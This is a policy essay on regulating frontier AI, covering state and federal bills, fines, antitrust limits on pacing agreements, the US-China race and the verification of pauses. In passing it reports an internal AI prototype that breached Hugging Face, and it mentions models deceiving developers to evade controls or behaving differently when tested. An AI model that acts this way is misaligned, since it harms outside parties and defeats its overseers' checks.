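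The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can demand access to it and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

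A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance which risks it would accept, and goes ahead with development, release or use only if the model's risks meet that standard. But each developer writes its own standard, under the Commission's oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

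California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

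That last rule makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is useful, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A policy full of phrases such as "strongly consider" is hard to violate, and SB 53 does not require the framework to be strict.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version replaced the ban with duties much like California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

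These state laws' definitions of catastrophe may fit AI agents badly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws count only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A group of agents that did $100 million of damage in each of 20 separate attacks would cause $2 billion of damage without any one attack crossing the damage threshold. A federal draft published in June 2026 left out the words "single incident".

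### Three bills for a federal regulator

OpenAI advocated licensing frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under a proposal from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, an independent body would have licensed the most sophisticated models, on condition that developers tested them before release and maintained risk management programmes. The federal government then moved away from licensing and opposed states that tried to regulate frontier AI.

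Three serious bills on frontier AI were in Congress by December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage covered | Release | Internal use and release | Evaluation of advanced models, with a power to block |
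| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Test for approval | The regulator must approve each release | The model must meet safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Main sanctions | No release without approval | Blocked release, civil penalties and liability | Blocked release |
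| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere. His bill puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate when harms are irreversible. But a licence for release wouldn't cover an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

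The SAFE AI Act would cover such a model. Government evaluators would test it before the company used it internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Hugging Face breach fits that description, but liability covers only harm that happens, and this near miss did so little damage that full compensation would have cost OpenAI very little.

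The draft is also the first of these bills to address the pace of AI development. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

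Under the quoted wording, the companies specify the bounds. If each company chose its own, the one with the loosest bound would set the pace for the others, much as one company does now. CAISI would have to hold all of them to the same limit for the clause to work as a common rule in Gan's sense.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The draft is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced in July, which concerns AI-generated sexual abuse images.

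Its worst problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's illustrative race. If developers are anywhere near automating their own research, a standard that applies from the middle of 2028 might arrive after the models it was meant for. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with interim standards based on the companies' own published frameworks, though some of these are weak.

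Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains the original July version, under which an Under Secretary of Commerce would license the outside verifiers and have 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules. Critical incidents included loss of control of a model and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Licensing the verifiers is a sensible lesson from Enron and Gujarat. Without binding safety standards, though, two verifiers could apply quite different tests to similar models, and a developer in a hurry would choose the more lenient verifier if it could.

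### The fight over state law

The three bills would leave state laws in place, which is new. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three states' laws on frontier developers. According to the legal institute LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

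Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

Companies fairly object to a patchwork of state laws, since fifty sets of forms would take up staff who could be testing models. But in a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued that a weak federal law that cancels stronger state ones can leave the public worse off than no federal law. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and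 for the government, not the companies, to set the standards.

The same objection applies to Anthropic's own proposal. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Amodei had publicly asked for AI to be regulated like aviation. Legislators should probably judge a company by the bill it drafts, even if it sincerely supports strict rules and left the drafting to its lawyers.

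### Warner's bills and the Senate

Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), takes a lighter approach based on access. It would require a developer to give the National Security Agency a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This capability-based definition is harder to game than a computing threshold but harder to apply, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the bill covers it.

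Under the bill, the NSA would share voluntary guidance with the developer. If the agency found on day 20 that the model could shut down a power grid, the company could still release it the next day. The bill also would not cover a model that the company only used internally.

Warner followed it with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill to create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected. So the Senate has not voted on the bill, and the objection shows little about how many senators would support it.

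Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models, companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection.

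In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, so the MONITOR Act had a month to pass when Schiff introduced it. Democrats take control in January, which should help all three frontier bills, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

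### Whether any bill asks about public benefit

The tests that Hashim and colleagues describe are all about danger. A developer could pass them with the drug-discovery model that displaces a million clerks, regardless of what happened to the clerks or how far the developer pulled ahead of its rivals. Licensing might even strengthen the developer's position, since rivals would have to wait for a license too.

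*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk by reference to a model's "anticipated benefits", which count in the developer's favor. This makes the safety test a kind of cost-benefit test. A regulator applying it would need to ask who estimated the benefits and who would receive them. Otherwise a company could use cures for patients to justify a danger to everyone, and owe nothing to the people whose jobs disappeared.

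Keeping wages and market power out of a safety licence is defensible. An agency that must decide within 45 days whether a model could help build a bioweapon already has a demanding job, and the FCC's history shows the risks of broad mandates. But some other law then has to cover effects on wages and market power, and none of the three frontier bills appears to do so.

### When a fine deters

A company deciding whether to break a release rule weighs what it would gain against the fine it expects to pay. Suppose releasing a model early, without a required test, earns $1 billion, and the authorities have a 50% chance of finding out. The expected fine is half the actual fine, so the company still profits from breaking the rule if the fine is below $2 billion. In general, a fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection to remove that profit. If the chance is only 10%, the fine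 has to exceed $10 billion.

Few of the laws and bills come close to making release conditional. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy professionals' association, reports that the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, while the June draft allowed $1 million per violation per day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their models for government testing before sale. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts that bill's fine at $1 million a day or more.

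| Law or bill | Fine | What it would take to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 2,000 violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | About 670 violations |
| Warner's July bill | At least $100,000 a day | 55 years at the minimum rate |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | At least $1 million a day | Five and a half years at the minimum rate |
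| June 2026 House draft | Up to $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting five and a half years |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue | Yearly revenue of $67 billion |

Two of these are minimum fines, so the final penalty could be much larger. But Warner's July bill gives a developer seven days' notice before any enforcement, and a company that withdraws the model and hands it to the NSA within that time pays no fine. A developer could therefore release a model early, win customers until the Attorney General sent notice, and then comply. Losing the product would hurt the developer, but the fine would not deter an early release.

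The European fine is the only one that rises with a company's revenue. If Anthropic matched its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.04 billion, just over the threshold. But the Act bases the fine on the previous year's revenue, which is far lower for a company growing this quickly.

Taking away the profit and catching more offenders can deter violations as much as larger fines. If a company that is caught also loses the whole $1 billion it gained, the fine needed at a 50% chance of detection falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. If evaluators inside the company also raise that chance to 90%, a fine of about $111 million is enough, but those evaluators would need a duty to report to the authorities.

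The calculation assumes that companies weigh only money, but they also care about their reputation and about keeping their executives out of court. But it also ignores competition. If breaking the rule decides which company leads the industry, the gain may be far more than $1 billion, and no court would impose a fine that large. When the gain is that large, blocking the release is much more reliable than punishing the company afterward.

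### Asking a court to stop development

State attorneys general have acted without waiting for Congress. Florida's attorney general has gone further than California's by seeking a halt to OpenAI's development. The request has not led to a halt so far, and OpenAI was still developing and releasing models in early December.

A court order to stop all development before trial would be remarkable. A state seeking such an injunction generally has to show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. The breach at Hugging Face helps show the risk of such harm, but a judge would probably ask why the order had to stop all development when stricter containment might prevent the same harm. The company would also object that one state was trying to control work done in another.

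A court order against OpenAI alone would achieve much less than a rule for all developers, because OpenAI's rivals could carry on. Lawsuits can do more to uncover facts. A court can make a company hand over internal messages and question its managers under oath, which could show whether anyone at OpenAI asked for more time before the breach.

### When rivals may agree on a pace

Companies could in principle write the common rule themselves, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, regardless of any benefit. They judge others by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train a larger model before 2028 would look a lot like a limit on output. Executives can go to prison for the worst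 violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Antitrust law covers agreements on the pace of innovation as well as on prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. They settled without admitting the conspiracy and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. A pacing agreement among AI developers would be very different morally, because it would slow dangerous technology rather than pollution controls, but it is not obvious that the difference would matter legally.

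Developers would reply that their agreement protects the public because racing makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, and said that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

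Companies can still legally lobby together for a law that limits them all. They can usually share safety research and testing methods, provided they do not use meetings to agree on launch dates. Each can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and watch whether others follow. The reciprocal restraint described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* needs no agreement, and American law generally permits rivals to behave alike if each decides for itself. The legal risk begins when they exchange assurances. A chief executive who privately tells a rival "we'll wait if you wait" may have made an illegal offer, and even a public statement of that kind carries some risk.

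The simplest way to make a common pace lawful is for the government to impose it. Companies obeying a limit set by CAISI under the SAFE AI Act would not need to agree on anything among themselves. Otherwise, Congress could exempt their agreements from antitrust law. One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is doubtful that the procedure could cover a slowdown, because the Act is meant to support production.

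A quicker but weaker option is a letter in which the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement. The department can change its mind, and the letter does not stop customers from suing.

Doctorow suspects that companies want a licence to stop competing. To guard against this, Congress could limit an exemption to restrictions on training and on the use of models in research, require the companies to publish their agreement, and exclude prices, customers and wages from it. The exemption could also expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. These terms would appeal less to a company that wanted a pause to collect its profits than to one that wanted time for safety work.

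Even then, the companies would need separate protection in Europe. EU law allows rivals to restrict competition only if their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The companies would have to persuade the European Commission that slowing capability development led to another kind of progress.

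## Whether conditions can bind rivals in other countries

Permission from Washington and Brussels would still leave developers in China free to carry on. The usual objection to release conditions in the United States therefore has three premises:

1. Conditions slow down the country that imposes them.
2. Its rival does not slow down.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than the danger that the conditions avoid.

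Whether a condition slows a country down depends on what it requires. California's disclosure rules give developers some extra paperwork. A 45-day review delays a release, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime. Limits on training or internal use, which pacing requires, do make a country fall behind its rivals.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead over China vary. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a Stanford study in April. That month, Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models were still several months or more behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the lead at seven months. The gap probably looks smaller on popular benchmarks than on long, difficult tasks, and nobody outside the companies can compare their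 unreleased models.

It is less clear that China would race regardless of what America did. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not their goal. Mateusz, in an essay at the research group Convergence Analysis, found no sign in early 2025 that the Communist Party was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that an American crash programme might provoke the race it was meant to win. But this evidence is old for such a fast-moving field, and it covers the government, not companies. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, openly aim for AGI and would probably keep going during an American pause, though perhaps without the money that a frightened government would give them.

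### How bad a Chinese lead would be

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules. Even people who agree must still weigh a Chinese lead against the danger of racing. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 25 points. The pause is worthwhile if a Chinese lead would be less than 40% as bad as the catastrophe. That condition is easy to accept if the catastrophe is human extinction, but much harder if it is an expensive accident.

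A lead in AI would matter most if it let one country dominate the other. Mateusz doubts that America could soon build a system capable of this, and notes that it did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite its overwhelming power. But the outcome of those wars depended more on its willingness to occupy a country than on its technology. James Fearon makes a better argument in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, because no government could rehearse a disarming first strike, and the country attacked could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. On this view, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

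If Fearon is wrong and a lead would be decisive, racing also becomes more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race also imply a higher risk of war between great powers. A country that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first has a reason to attack before that happens.

### A lead as a budget

The objection also assumes that the delay would last longer than the lead. If a country is six months ahead of a rival moving at constant speed, it can pause for six months before the rival catches up, or work at half speed for a year. A four-month pause would leave only two months for any later pause.

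Copying makes this budget larger. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn. If its own research moves at a constant speed, it catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If copying provides 80% of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. So even a rival that tries to carry on at full speed slows down when the leader does.

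The table shows Gan's results for a follower six months behind, with simple arithmetic for the first and last rows.

| Situation | Months until the follower catches a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Follower keeps a constant speed | 6 |
| Copying provides 81% of its progress at first | 12 |
| The same, with copying halved | 14.9 |
| The same, with its own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| The same, with its research capacity growing half as fast | 13.3 |
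| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | 4.4 |
| Follower steals the leader's newest model | 0 |

The 81% follows from the AI Futures Project's judgment, rather than any measurement, that a rival four to eight months behind would take about a year to catch up.

A country that stole the weights of the newest American model would immediately have the same capability, erasing the lead that lets American developers pause. America would still have more chips and might pull ahead again, but it could no longer pause without falling behind. A developer that wants time for safety work therefore has a strong reason to spend money on security first.

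Chip controls work more slowly. The Council on Foreign Relations calls export controls the only American tool that can slow China's AI development, and estimates that loosening them could add two to three years' worth of growth to China's computing power in 2026 alone. The United States tightened the controls again just before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Gan's model, slower growth in computing power gains less time than better security does, but computing power matters more if the follower relies on its own research.

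It also matters when the leader uses its lead to slow down. In Gan's model, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of global catastrophe. A cap on monthly risk slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up with equally dangerous models, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 97%. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance from 80% to 29%.

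If both countries pause for those 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 27%, which is hardly better. But an agreement lets them pause for longer without anyone losing the lead, and a 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. If the follower continues development to the end and it stays dangerous, the chance is 79% even with a 24-month pause. A pause therefore helps far more if the countries use it to share safety research or agree on how both will restart.

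### When two countries would both hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines when such restraint would suit both sides. In its model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x, below 50%, of building AGI first.

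Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 30%, the gain is 12. The expected payoffs to one country are then:

| Cost of acceleration | Both careful | It alone accelerates | Its rival alone accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 72 | 48 | 60 |
| 15 | 70 | 67 | 43 | 55 |
| 30 | 70 | 52 | 28 | 40 |

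At a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. Above 12, careful development by both is stable, but so is a race, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. At a cost of 15, a country should be careful only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will be. At 30, it needs to be only 40% sure.

In a repeated version, AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. If careful development earns more than accelerated development during that time, restraint is easier when AGI seems distant. With a cost of 10 and a 10% chance of arrival each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.2 more per round, compared with 2 more if the chance is 50%. But accelerated development could easily earn more, and a long wait would then make restraint harder.

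Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same stakes, agree about the danger and control their companies. They also assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which they acknowledge could be wrong. This last assumption matters a great deal because it means that a country facing a reckless rival gains no safety by being careful. If the danger instead lowered payoffs by 15 when one country accelerated and by 30 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 43 by being careful and 40 by joining in, so it would hold back even if its rival did not.

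Making the technology safer does not always reduce the risk of disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose between more capable and safer versions of a technology. Suppose a modest system carries a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful one carries 20%, so both states choose the modest one. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 8%, they may switch to it, which raises the risk they face from 2% to 8%. If further research cut that risk below 2%, they would be safer than they were with the modest system.

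This reversal is less likely between bitter enemies, who may already be using the powerful version. But a capable state that is slightly behind a bitter enemy may cut corners to win, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Chip controls that keep China close behind but unable to catch up could therefore be more dangerous than controls that leave it far behind.

### Checking a rival's chips, data centres and models

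Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

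No single method would be enough to check such a pause.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to buyer | Large purchases that a country has not declared | Smuggled chips, old stocks and what anyone uses the chips for |
| Watching data centres by satellite and measuring their power use | Large new sites | Small or hidden sites, and a switch from serving customers to training |
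| Inspecting sites and training records | A forbidden training run at a declared site | Undeclared sites, false records and better algorithms |
| Testing each other's models | Dangerous abilities in the models that each side submits | Models that it keeps back, or that behave differently in tests |

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a company could switch that cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model without changing the building. To detect the switch, inspectors would have to look inside, where they might also see military work and trade secrets.

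In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control for this reason. They propose a cartel of states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. This distinction could help verify limits on weapons, but not a pause in general capability, since the most powerful model might well be civilian.

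Shared evaluations can also reveal secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons shows a rival which knowledge the test's designers think matters. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs possible projects against four such risks. Rivals may also doubt an honest warning. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, competing labs discount evidence of danger because they suspect that a rival has exaggerated it to slow them down. Governments have at least as much reason for suspicion, so they should run some tests jointly, with each side's experts watching the results come in.

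### How quickly inspectors must find a cheat

In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes development at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster, in 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

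Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, successful cheating 3.2, and a renewed race 1.0. If cheating has a 32% chance of being discovered in time and restarting the race, its expected value is also 2.5, so a country gains nothing by cheating. But as the time available to discover cheating shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more inspection. After 18.9 months, inspection costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

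The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would therefore need cheaper inspection or other help. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months in Gan's example, because a safer pause is worth more to them. Negotiators could also limit the number of new chips, since growth in the chip supply shortens the agreement.

The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the simulation instead, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. With those risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A 32% chance of discovery also gives cheats a 68% chance of going undetected, which few governments would accept. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much inspection, which in the example would cost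 governments far more than they gain.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a cheat gains only extra profit, firms could tolerate much longer secrecy. In Gan's game, a cheat gains a decisive strategic position just by passing the paused leader. But in the same calibration, the leader can restart after 36 months and still finish first. The short deadlines therefore apply only if a country can use a temporary lead to do lasting damage.

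### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could restrain each other without an agreement. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* quotes them as saying that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" before a rival can use superintelligence against them. A government might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence alone.

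Unlike an agreement, this kind of deterrence gives inspectors no right to look, so it depends on spies. The objection in AI Frontiers' title is serious because a breakthrough may be a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre, which spies could miss. A government won't act on a breakthrough it misses, and it may attack over one that never happened. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% a month, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 45%.

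Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that a country may not know who sabotaged it, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. He notes that governments could hide and harden their AI projects, or reassure their rivals by being open. Hiding a project from saboteurs would also hide it from inspectors, making any later agreement harder to verify. The threat of sabotage may still give governments a reason to negotiate, but it looks like a poor substitute for an agreement.

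### What the United States and China have agreed

The third step of Amodei's plan requires agreements with authoritarian governments. By early December 2026, the United States and China had talked about AI at the highest level but had not signed a binding agreement on it.

At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Reports differ on what they agreed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the channel as already decided. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that they agreed only to continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments". A channel would be useful if an American model broke into a Chinese network,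 since Beijing might otherwise take the intrusion for an attack. But it would not limit what either country could build.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasizes their disagreement. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can accept a few guardrails with one rival and still reject global rules.

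The most specific promise became public the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower promise about major decisions and adds that neither side has explained how it would work. A drone that chose its own target might break Bessent's version of the promise but not the narrower one. Neither version would restrict the training or release of a civilian model.

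### The Manchester Compact

Britain has put more in writing, but so far only as its own proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

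- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

These guardrails largely overlap with Weidinger's three assurances, but they are not yet testable conditions. The independent experts could check a developer but not necessarily stop it, and none of the guardrails limits the pace of development. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These details could let an inspector check the first guardrail, for instance by specifying how quickly a developer must be able to shut down its agents.

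Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids slowing only British companies, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept conditions it has not yet imposed at home. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that the effort needs both the United States and China. G20 declarations require consensus and do not bind members, so even a signed compact would need national laws and some form of inspection to support it. Britain could start with the incident reports, which would not require anyone to develop AI more slowly and would give American and Chinese officials practice in checking each other's claims.
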